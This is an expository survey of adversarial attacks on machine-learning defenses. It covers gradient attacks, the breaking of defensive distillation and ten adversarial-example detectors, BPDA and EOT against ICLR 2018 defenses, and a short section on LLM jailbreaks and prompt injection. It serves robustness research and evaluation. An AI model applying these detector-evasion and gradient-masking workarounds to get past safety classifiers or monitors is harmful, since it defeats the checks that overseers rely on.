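# Published machine-learning safety defenses and the attacks that broke them

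## What a defense claims and how an attack refutes it

A defense is a published method whose authors claim that it makes a model resist a stated kind of attack or misuse. A break shows that the method fails under the conditions in which its authors said it would work. Much of the early work on both concerned image classifiers, which assign a label such as "panda" to a picture; more recent work deals largely with language models. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that few defenses had withstood attacks designed against them and that other researchers quickly refuted most papers proposing one. It also gives a ratio of one paper re-examining old defenses for every ten proposing new ones, so a defense may remain unbroken only because nobody has tried to break it.

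### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make a neural network misclassify an image by changing it in a way that a person hardly notices. They found the change by searching for whatever most increased the network's error. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images, which suggested that the weakness was not specific to one training run.

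Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. Take an input x with true label y, a distance measure D, and a small number ε, the perturbation budget. Then x' is an adversarial example if

D(x, x') ≤ ε, and the model gives x' a label other than y.

The details of the definition vary between papers (many also require that the model classify the original x correctly), but the reasoning is the same in all of them. A change this small should not alter what the picture shows, so a model that changes its answer has made a mistake.

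For images, D is usually the max-norm, written ℓ∞, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. A frequent budget in this literature is 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 steps on the whole-number scale from 0 to 255 that digital images commonly use. A pixel value of 120 may then end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and every other pixel may independently move up or down by as much as 8 steps. A much smaller budget can be enough to fool a network. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used a budget of 0.007, which for the network it attacked corresponded to one step on the 0–255 scale, and the network labeled a picture of a panda "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

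Goodfellow and his co-authors explained why one step per pixel is enough by considering a simple linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker changes every pixel value by ε, raising those with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights, the sum shifts by ε·m·n, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight. In a larger picture, the limit on each pixel stays the same but n grows, so the shift grows too. With 150,000 pixel values, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the shift is 10.5. Random changes of the same size would typically shift the sum by only about 0.03 because they mostly cancel out, so random noise makes a weak attack. Training on noise also gave little protection, as networks that Goodfellow and his co-authors trained on noisy images still misclassified 86 to 90% of the adversarial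 examples.

### Searching with gradients

The attacker therefore has to know which way to push each pixel, and the gradient supplies this. Training a network relies on a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient gives, for every weight in the network, how the loss would change if that weight moved a little, and training moves the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker runs the same calculation on the pixels, leaves the weights alone, and moves the pixels so that the loss rises. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and his co-authors, spends the whole budget in one step:

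x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y)).

Here L is the loss and ∇ₓ L is its gradient with respect to the input. This single step, with a budget of 0.25, raised the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9% on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

One step works well only as long as the loss keeps rising in a straight line, and in a deep network it may not. Projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the natural attack to test against, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

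xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) ).

The attacker starts from a random point within the budget, moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and then applies Π, the projection, which clips any pixel that has left the allowed region back to its edge. Suppose the pixel that began at 120 has a limit of 8 and the gradient keeps pushing it upward by 2. It climbs to 126, then to 128, then to 130, and the projection returns it to 128. The attacker also has to keep every value within the range of a valid image, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) points out. The loop goes on until the loss stops rising. (The name says "descent" because the procedure descends on the negative of the loss.)

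This search is not guaranteed to find the worst input in the region. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no other attack that uses only gradients would do much better. The result is decent evidence for the networks they examined, on two datasets of small images. It does not apply to a defense that makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. This effect is called gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients when it results from the defense's design.

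Researchers report the outcome of an attack as robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack, or as attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the forbidden behavior. If a model labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly and still labels 460 of those correctly under attack, its accuracy is 95% and its measured robust accuracy is 46%. The measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, since a better attack could lower it. Combining attacks can also lower it. If one attack fools a model on half of the images and another fools it on the other half, robust accuracy is 50% against each attack alone but 0% when both are counted. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to count, for each image, whether any attack succeeded.

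### Threat models and Kerckhoffs's principle

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, wants, and may change. The attacker may aim for any wrong label or for a particular one. For a malware detector, the only error that matters may be classifying a malicious program as harmless. For images, a perturbation budget usually limits what the attacker may change.

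A white-box attacker can see the model's weights and compute gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. A defense that holds against every white-box attacker also holds against black-box attackers, who can do less, but one that holds against black-box attackers may still fail against white-box ones.

To refute a defense, an attack must also stay within the defense's threat model. Carlini and his co-authors give the example of a defense claimed to resist changes of up to 1.5 in ℓ2 distance (the straight-line distance between two images). An attack that stays within 0.1 in max-norm but exceeds 1.5 in ℓ2 may reveal something useful about the system, but it does not break the defense, because the change is larger than the defense was claimed to resist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) followed this rule in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacking each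 defense within the limits set in its own paper.

Limits of this kind may not describe any real attacker. Mucsányi and colleagues argue that someone who can edit the pixels inside a company's system might as well change the prediction directly, and that stickers on road signs are a more plausible threat. They add that pixel distances match human vision poorly, since shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is invisible to a person but very large in ℓ2 distance. Carlini and colleagues concede that the small-change threat model is highly limited, but they argue that a model that fails against such a restricted attacker will almost certainly fail against a less restricted one. This is a good reason to take successful attacks seriously. It lends much less support to a defense that withstands small pixel changes, because that does not imply resistance to anything else.

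The field follows a rule from cryptography about what to assume the attacker knows. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher must not depend on the secrecy of its design, so only the key has to stay secret. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, someone evaluating a machine-learning defense should assume that the attacker knows exactly how it works. This is realistic for a published defense, since the attacker can read the paper.

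Carlini and his co-authors allow a defense to keep a secret only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions, as long as the attacker knows how the system draws them. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

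The principle implies that a defense needs to be tested with adaptive attacks, which someone designs after the defense is fixed and with knowledge of how it works. A static evaluation instead runs the defense against a fixed collection of old attacks. Researchers developed and tuned those attacks against earlier models, so a new defense may stop them merely by breaking an assumption they relied on. Carlini and his co-authors call resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient" and consider a test limited to such attacks to be of very little use.

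### One success against any number of failures

According to Athalye and colleagues, an attacker needs to demonstrate only one way around a defense, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Failed attacks provide little evidence, if any, that a defense is secure. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches deliberately may find one at once.

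The same imbalance exists throughout computer security. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, observed that people can see that a system is insecure but can never see that it is secure, because years without a breach do not rule out a later one. He mentions using a six-character password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but by his argument, this does not show whether the password is strong or has just not been attacked yet.

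Herley's point applies to machine-learning defenses with a qualification. A claim about given test images and a given ε does not involve future inputs, so in principle one could check it completely by trying every allowed variant of every image. In practice there are too many variants. A color picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and with 8 steps allowed in either direction each value has up to 17 settings, which makes about 10³⁷⁸⁰ variants of one picture. For some networks, a mathematical proof can replace this search. Even then, Carlini and colleagues note, the proof generally covers a specific set of examples and gives no assurance about the next image the system receives.

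Failed attacks are also weak evidence that a defense works because the person running the attack may have made a mistake. Some mistakes are easy to catch. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale, they can turn any picture uniform gray, so an evaluation that reports better-than-chance accuracy under those conditions must have used a faulty attack. Subtler errors don't produce such an impossible result, and the people who built the defense are badly placed to find them, having just spent months trying to make attacks fail. Carlini and his co-authors ask them to then try as hard as they can to break their own defense.

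Claims of robustness still have value. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) compares them to scientific theories as Karl Popper described them and to mathematical theorems as Imre Lakatos described them. Both improve as critics find counterexamples. On this view, a defense deserves more credit the better the attempts to refute it, provided its claim is precise enough to test.

### The terms for language models

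A language model takes in text and produces more text, one small piece (a token) at a time. Its weights are the numbers fixed by training. Its internal activations are the numbers its layers compute while turning an input into an output, so they change with every input. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Anyone can download and change the weights of an open-weight model, so an attacker can fine-tune it too. A threat model for such a system has to specify whether the defense should survive fine-tuning by an attacker.

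Jailbreaks and prompt injections are two kinds of attack that work through text alone. A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else attacks the user by hiding instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and these instructions divert the model from the user's task. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested twelve published defenses against these attacks. It treats both as instances of the adversarial problem that researchers had already studied for a decade with images.

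Testing a language model differs from testing an image classifier in several ways. A jailbreak has no natural ε, since the user may type anything. Text also comes in discrete tokens, which can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can, so gradient-based search is much less reliable. An algorithm that takes little computation, such as projected gradient descent, beats any human attacker against image classifiers, but Nasr and colleagues report that skilled people still routinely outdo automated attacks on language models. Black-box access also needs a more precise description, because some attackers see the model's probability for each possible next token and others see only the finished text. Scoring is harder too, because a person or program has to judge whether an answer really contains the forbidden content, whereas a classifier's label can simply be compared with the correct one. A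 careless scoring rule can inflate an attack success rate, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

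## Defensive distillation and ten detectors of adversarial examples, 2016–2017

Defensive distillation trains an image classifier in a way meant to make adversarial examples hard to find. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported that it cut one attack's success rate on handwritten digits from 95.89% to 0.45% (*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*). Eight months later, Carlini and Wagner (2016) slightly modified the same attack and succeeded on 96.4% of images (*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*).

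### Training on soft labels

The last layers of a classifier compute one number per class, called a logit, and a function called the softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities. If two classes have logits 10 apart, the weaker one gets a probability of about 0.00005 at T = 1 but 0.38 at T = 20.

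To apply the defense, Papernot and colleagues train a first network at a high temperature on the ordinary labels. They then run it on the training images and keep its probabilities as "soft labels". A badly written 7, for instance, might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". A second network of the same design learns from these soft labels at the same high temperature. To classify new images, they run this second network at temperature 1. (Hinton and colleagues had introduced distillation to compress a large network into a smaller one, whereas here both networks are the same size.)

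The soft labels were meant to discourage overconfident predictions and produce a smoother function, less sensitive to small changes in the input. To support this, Papernot and colleagues derived that if the logits stay fixed, raising the temperature T shrinks the gradient of every output probability with respect to every pixel. They expected the weights to keep this low sensitivity after T went back to 1, though they said this needed further formal analysis.

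Their test attack made large changes to a small share of the pixels, up to 112 of the 784 in a digit image, and tried to produce each of the nine wrong labels in turn. On MNIST, it succeeded 91% of the time at T = 1, 24.67% at T = 5, 1.34% at T = 20 and 0.45% at T = 100. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color images in ten classes, distillation at T = 100 cut the attack's success rate from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defense also worked against the fast gradient sign method. The original paper said it was "not clear" how an attacker who knew about the defense could exploit that knowledge.

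### Gradients that round to zero

The derivation holds the logits fixed, but training changes them. The network has to match its labels after the softmax has divided the logits by T, so it learns logits roughly T times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of an image's logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in one distilled at T = 100. At test time T is 1, so the softmax no longer scales these large logits down.

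This has a drastic effect on the gradient. With the usual loss, the gradient with respect to the input is

∇ₓL = Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) ∇ₓzᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Take two classes whose logits differ by 10. The wrong class has a probability of about 0.00005, so the gradient is small but still points somewhere, and the fast gradient sign method needs only its sign. If distillation stretches the gap to 1,000, the probability becomes about 10⁻⁴³⁴. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores 0 for the wrong class and exactly 1 for the correct one. Every term in the sum is then zero, and the attack leaves the image as it was.

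Multiplying all the logits by 100 does not change which of them is largest, so by itself it cannot change any image's label or remove an adversarial example. It only hides from the attacker how to change an image to find one, which makes this a case of gradient masking.

Papernot and colleagues had recorded a sign of this problem. Without distillation, 8 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had a mean gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰, compared with 7,908 at T = 100. They took the drop as evidence of a smoother model, but they computed in 32-bit precision, and numbers that small are close to the smallest that format can represent.

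Carlini and Wagner recovered the gradient by dividing the logits by the temperature T before the softmax. With this and two minor changes to how the attack picked pixels, they made the distilled network give 96.4% of MNIST images the wrong label they had chosen, while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network, although they warned that the comparison was not entirely fair because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

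Rounding does not explain every failed attack. The original version of the pixel-picking attack worked on logits, so it had a usable gradient. But it gave changes in irrelevant, very negative logits as much weight as changes in the leading ones, and distillation magnified that flaw. Dividing by T also failed to make the fast gradient sign method work, and the two authors said they could not explain why.

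### The Carlini–Wagner attack

A longer paper followed within weeks. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built a new attack that never uses the softmax. The attacker picks a target label t and looks for the change δ that minimizes

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x') = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x')ᵢ − Z(x')ₜ , −κ ).

Z(x')ᵢ is the logit of class i. The first term keeps the change small, and the second measures how far the target's logit is below the highest logit among the other classes. If that highest logit is 1,000 and the target's is 0, f is 1,000, and a change that narrows the gap to 990 lowers f by 10 even though the rounded probabilities are still 1 and 0. Once the target leads by κ, f stops falling and the attack only shrinks the change, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, points out for κ = 0. A larger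 κ makes the network misclassify the example more confidently. The constant c balances the two terms, and the attack finds it by binary search.

Using logits matters even without a defense. When Carlini and Wagner used probabilities in the same formula to attack an ordinary MNIST network with random target labels, they succeeded on 44 to 74% of images, depending on how they kept pixels within the valid range. They succeeded on 100% with logits. The gradient of a probability is tiny near the original image and becomes very large on the way to an adversarial one, so no single value of c works for the whole search.

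Against networks distilled at T = 100, the attack succeeded on 100% of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, whether it limited the ℓ2 distance, the largest change to any pixel, or the number of pixels changed. On MNIST, the last version changed an average of 19 pixels for a random target and 36 for the hardest target, well under the 112-pixel limit on the attacker in the defense's original evaluation. Raising the temperature from 1 to 100 had no visible effect on the distance to the nearest adversarial example (a correlation of −0.05).

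Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added "almost no value", though their figures show slightly more benefit than that. For random targets, the mean ℓ2 distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and nearly doubled on CIFAR-10, from 0.33 to 0.60. Still, a distance of 0.60 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each color value by less than 3 steps out of 255.

They also broke the defense without using its gradients, by making high-confidence adversarial examples on an ordinary network and testing them on the distilled one. With a large enough κ, nearly all of them transferred, though κ had to be about twice as large as for transfer between two ordinary networks. Papernot and colleagues had noted that adversarial examples transfer between models, so this attack was within their threat model.

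In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), members of the original team conceded that attackers could evade the method and proposed a variant. According to *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022), the variant adds a measure of the network's uncertainty and an extra class for adversarial inputs. By 2017, several other groups had also given up on labeling adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect and reject them.

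### Ten ways to detect an adversarial example

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten adversarial-example detectors from seven papers. Three train a neural network to recognize adversarial examples, either from the image or from the classifier's inner layers. Three use principal component analysis, which rewrites data as a sum of patterns ordered by how much the training data varies along each. Two test statistically whether inputs come from the same distribution as natural images. One blurs the image and examines the result. The last uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and checks whether repeated predictions disagree.

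The study considers three attackers. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know there is a detector and attacks only the classifier. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and all its parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and training method, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

The table gives the results for the first two. Distances are mean ℓ2 distances, and on an unprotected MNIST network the figure is 2.05.

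| Detector | Zero-knowledge attacker | Perfect-knowledge attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | MNIST: 98.5% detected. CIFAR-10: 70%, with 40% false alarms | 100% success on MNIST, distance 2.26 |
| Separate network that reads the image | MNIST: 98% detected. CIFAR-10: as above | 100% success on MNIST, distance 2.31 |
| Separate network that reads inner layers | CIFAR-10: 81% detected, with 28% false alarms | Evaded on CIFAR-10, distance up from 0.169 to 0.227 |
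| Principal components of the image | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded on MNIST |
| Classifier restricted to the first principal components | No separate test | MNIST: easier to fool than almost any ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of inner layers | First stage: 62% detected with 37% false alarms on MNIST, 56% with 40% on CIFAR-10 | No separate attack necessary |
| Statistical comparison of two sets of images | Fails on both datasets | No separate attack necessary |
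| Density of similar training images | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded on MNIST, distance 3.81 |
| Disagreement under dropout | 75% detected on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success, distance 3.68 on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring | MNIST: 80% of low-confidence examples no longer fool the classifier | No increase in distance |

Several detectors failed against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. The detector that uses the classifier's inner layers caught 99% of examples from older, simpler attacks. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, it caught 81% and also rejected 28% of genuine images, which would make it useless in most applications.

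MNIST also made some of the methods look more effective than they were. Adversarial digits do differ from natural ones in their last principal components, but Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the blank border around each MNIST digit. Those border pixels are nearly always exactly 0 in natural digits, and a typical attack makes some of them slightly positive. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no blank border. The density method did even worse on CIFAR-10, where 80% of adversarial examples looked more typical of their class than the originals did.

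### The detector as part of the target

An attacker who knows about a detector can treat it as part of the model. Suppose a classifier has N classes and a detector outputs a number D(x), positive when it flags the input. Carlini and Wagner define a combined classifier G that keeps the N original logits and adds one more:

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ.

If the largest ordinary logit is 20 and D is 0.5, the extra class gets 30 and wins, so G labels the input "adversarial". If D is −0.5, the extra class gets 10 and loses. An input that G assigns to the target label therefore fools the classifier and passes the detector at once, and the attacker can run the earlier attack on G unchanged. For the density method they instead added a second penalty to the objective, which is positive only while the density of x' is too low:

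‖x − x'‖₂² + c · ( ℓ(x') + ℓ₂(x') ).

Here ℓ is the earlier f, and ℓ₂ is the penalty for being detectable. The detector adds a second condition to the search, and it helps only if few nearby images meet both conditions. For most of the ten detectors, many nearby images met both.

Dropout was the hardest case. The first attack on it used a combined classifier like G, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples. An evaluator who stopped there might have called the defense fairly robust. The two authors looked for the reason and found that the detector computes disagreement from probabilities instead of logits, so that again no value of c worked. They then fixed several random versions of the network and minimized the average loss over all of them, which gave the 98% in the table. They call dropout the only one of the ten that is "not completely broken", since it multiplied the necessary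 distance on CIFAR-10 by about five, although people still could not see the changes. (They also say that it required the largest distance of all on MNIST, but their own figure for the density method is higher.)

Hiding the detector's parameters did not help much either. A limited-knowledge attacker can train a copy on other data, craft adversarial examples against the copy, and use them on the original. Against the extra-class detector this worked 98% of the time, the same as against an undefended network, and the mean distance rose only from 5.1 to 5.3. Against the dropout detector it worked 90% of the time, rising to 98% with 15% more distortion.

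Seven of the ten detectors had no public code, so Carlini and Wagner had to reimplement them. They found the detector that reads inner layers very hard to train, so its poor detection rate may partly reflect their reimplementation. The evasion results are less open to this doubt, because the same method worked against detectors that performed as originally reported on the older attacks.

The Carlini–Wagner attack has become a common benchmark for new defenses, as *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) notes. Running it unmodified is a better test than the fast gradient sign method alone, but it is still a static evaluation. The dropout detector would have passed it on CIFAR-10, with a detection rate of 95%.

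## Nine image-classifier defenses from ICLR 2018

By 2018, researchers usually tested a new defense against iterative attacks such as projected gradient descent, and some defenses appeared to withstand them. Athalye and colleagues attacked nine defenses from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially. The work won a best paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

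### Choosing and attacking the nine

In a talk about the study, Athalye and colleagues counted thirteen defense papers at ICLR that year. They selected the nine that argued for white-box robustness without offering a mathematical proof. The published study names three of the other four, two that came with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. One of the nine was a measure called local intrinsic dimensionality. Its authors had argued that it detects adversarial examples and is hard to evade, but they told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended it as a defense.

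The nine papers were not careless. According to the talk, most of them spent about half their length on evaluation.

Athalye and two colleagues attacked each defense on a dataset and under a threat model for which its creators had claimed robustness. They had white-box access but did not know which random numbers a defense would draw for an image. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they took on the harder task of producing a randomly chosen wrong label, because making a network confuse two breeds of dog would prove little. They reproduced the original claims against the original attacks before trying their own, and showed their results to the defenses' creators.

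The table gives the accuracy that remained. The ℓ2 budgets are root-mean-square changes per pixel value.

| Defense | Dataset | Budget | Gradients | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | Shattered | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 (ℓ2) | Shattered | 0% |
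| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | Stochastic | 0% |
| Input randomization | ImageNet | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 (ℓ2) | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | Not obfuscated | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (ℓ∞) | Not obfuscated | 15% |

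Adversarial training means training a model on attacks recomputed against it at every step. The three attackers could not reduce its accuracy below what Mądry and colleagues had claimed, and it has withstood attacks since. They could not refute the accuracy claimed for cascade adversarial training either, but that claim was much lower than the more than 70% that ordinary adversarial training keeps at the same perturbation limit of 0.015.

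Some of the study's figures are inconsistent. Its text gives 16% for cascade adversarial training and a budget of 0.05 for the input transformations. It also reports 2% accuracy for local intrinsic dimensionality at a budget of 0.015 but 5% at twice that budget, even though a larger budget can only help the attacker. These inconsistencies don't make any broken defense secure, but the exact percentages are less reliable than the conclusions about which defenses failed.

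### Shattered gradients

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong because the defense contains a step that is numerically unstable or has no usable derivative. Rounding is the simplest case. Take a classifier with a single input x and the score

s(x) = 2.8 − 5g(x),

where g rounds x to one decimal. A positive score means label A and a negative score means label B. At x = 0.52, g(x) is 0.5 and the score is +0.3. Moving x to 0.51 or 0.53 leaves g(x) at 0.5, so the true gradient is zero and gradient descent has nowhere to go. Yet an adversarial example is close by, since 0.56 rounds to 0.6 and gives a score of −0.2.

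Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, gets around shattered gradients. A network computes its output in a forward pass and its gradient in a backward pass, which works back from the output to the input one step at a time. BPDA keeps the forward pass unchanged and replaces only the troublesome step of the backward pass with a smooth function that roughly matches it. Rounding changes x very little, so the attacker can treat g as the identity function, whose slope is 1. The slope of the score is then −5 instead of 0, so raising x lowers the score. Raising x by 0.1, to 0.62, changes g(x) to 0.6 and the score from +0.3 to −0.2.

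For a defense that processes an image with g and then classifies it with f, where g(x) ≈ x, the approximation at an image x̂ is

∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at g(x̂).

More generally, the attacker can use any differentiable function that approximates the step it replaces. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations.

The forward pass has to stay exact, because otherwise the attacker fools a different classifier. Suppose x starts at 0.58, where the true score is −0.2, and the attacker wants a positive score. If the identity replaces rounding in both passes, the computed score at 0.555 is +0.025, so the attacker stops there. But the true score is still −0.2, because 0.555 rounds to 0.6. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both passes, the attack failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against thermometer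 encoding.

Rounding also occurs outside defenses, because developers often quantize models, which means storing their numbers at a few fixed levels to save memory. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) notes that heavy quantization creates a false sense of security by making gradients vanish or become chaotic. An attacker can compute the adversarial example on a full-precision copy and transfer it to the quantized model.

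The input transformations in the table are close to the toy case. Guo and colleagues proposed changing each image before classifying it, and compared five methods: cropping and rescaling it, storing its colors at lower precision, compressing it as a JPEG, dropping random pixels and filling them in smoothly, and rebuilding it from patches of clean images. The best of these kept over 60% accuracy under the strongest attack Guo's team tried. Athalye and colleagues used the identity as a stand-in for precision reduction and JPEG compression, averaged over the random choices in the randomized transformations, and reached the chosen wrong label on every image.

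Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) needed no new gradient at all. It looks at the distances r₁ to r_k from an input to its k nearest neighbors among clean examples, measured inside the network:

LID(x) = −( (1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ/r_k) )⁻¹.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is large when an image's nearest neighbors are all about equally far away, and Ma and colleagues found that it was larger for adversarial examples than for ordinary images. They tried an attack that also penalized high LID, with no limit on how much it could change the image, and it never succeeded. As the attack changes an image, the nearest neighbors change too, so a gradient computed for the current neighbors leads in the wrong direction. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made adversarial examples that the classifier mislabeled with high confidence. The detector accepted 97% of these as ordinary images,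 compared with 98% of unaltered images.

### Thermometer encoding with adversarial training

Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, started from Goodfellow's explanation that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly (Goodfellow was one of the authors). They replaced each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones that fills up like a thermometer. With l levels, the entries are

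τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise.

For l = 10, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The network can treat each entry separately, so its response to a pixel need not be linear. But the encoding changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

Buckman and colleagues knew that ordinary gradient descent could not work on this input, so they designed their own attack, logit-space projected gradient ascent. They used it both to test and to train the network. On CIFAR-10, they reported that accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack rose from 50.00% to 79.16%, which would have been a very large improvement over adversarial training alone.

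Their black-box test should have raised doubts, because an attacker who had never seen the network apparently did better than one with full access to it. When they made adversarial examples on an ordinary adversarially trained network and transferred them to the defended one, accuracy fell to 67%.

Athalye and colleagues applied BPDA with a smooth version of the encoding,

τ̂(x)ₖ = min( max( x − k/l, 0 ), 1 ).

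For 0.66 this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros, and rounding every entry up restores 1111110000. (The study rounds the entries down, which must be a mistake, because that would turn nearly all of them into 0.) The smooth version has a nonzero slope wherever an entry is above 0, so the attacker can tell which way to move each pixel.

Without adversarial training, thermometer encoding kept 50% accuracy against the attack in its original paper, which allowed perturbations of up to 0.031. BPDA reduced accuracy to 1% with perturbations half that size and to 0% at the full size, so the encoding by itself added no measurable robustness. With adversarial training, the three attackers reproduced the claimed 80% accuracy, then reduced it to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training keeps without the encoding.

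The encoding therefore weakened adversarial training, which is a good defense. Adversarial training makes a network resistant to the attack used in training, and the encoding forced Buckman and colleagues to train on a weak one. They tested the network with the same weak attack, so the test could not reveal the problem.

### Stochastic gradients

A defense can also randomly change the network or the input image before each classification. The attacker then computes a gradient for a different random version from the one the defender uses.

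Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, randomized a classifier's input without retraining the classifier. They rescaled each 299-by-299-pixel image to a random size of up to 330 pixels per side, then placed it at a random position on a black 331-by-331 background. This gives 12,528 possible patterns for every image. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by at most 2.7 percentage points. A version that added adversarial training came second among 107 entries in a 2017 competition for defenses.

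Xie and colleagues tested their defense against an attacker who didn't know about its randomization, one who used a single fixed pattern, and one who tried to fool 21 fixed patterns at once. The third was the strongest, reducing the accuracy of Inception-v3, a standard image classifier, to 32.8% with the fast gradient sign method and to 62.9% with the Carlini–Wagner attack. Xie and colleagues wrote that a still stronger attack, on all the patterns, would be "computationally impossible" and might not converge.

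In the paper's own results, Carlini–Wagner examples built against 21 patterns reduced accuracy to 0.6% on those patterns, but accuracy rose to 62.9% when the defense drew new ones. This suggests that 21 patterns were not enough because the attack overfitted to them.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) avoids this by attacking the average over all random versions. If t is a random transformation from a distribution T, the attacker uses

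∇ₓ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ₓ f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x)),

where t₁ to t_k are fresh samples at every step. The equation says that the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients, and a small sample is enough to estimate it. There is no need to go through 12,528 patterns at once. The estimate at any one step is noisy, but the noise differs from step to step while the useful direction persists, and with no fixed set of patterns there is nothing to overfit to.

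With EOT, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% and made the network give the wrong label they had chosen for every image. They counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong in ten runs out of ten. They also limited pixel changes to about 8 steps on the 0–255 scale, while the attack that left accuracy at 32.8% had used 10. Their result is for Inception-v3, not the adversarially trained version that did well in the competition. In their talk, they said that they had not usually tested defenses combined with adversarial training, and that some combinations were worse than adversarial training alone.

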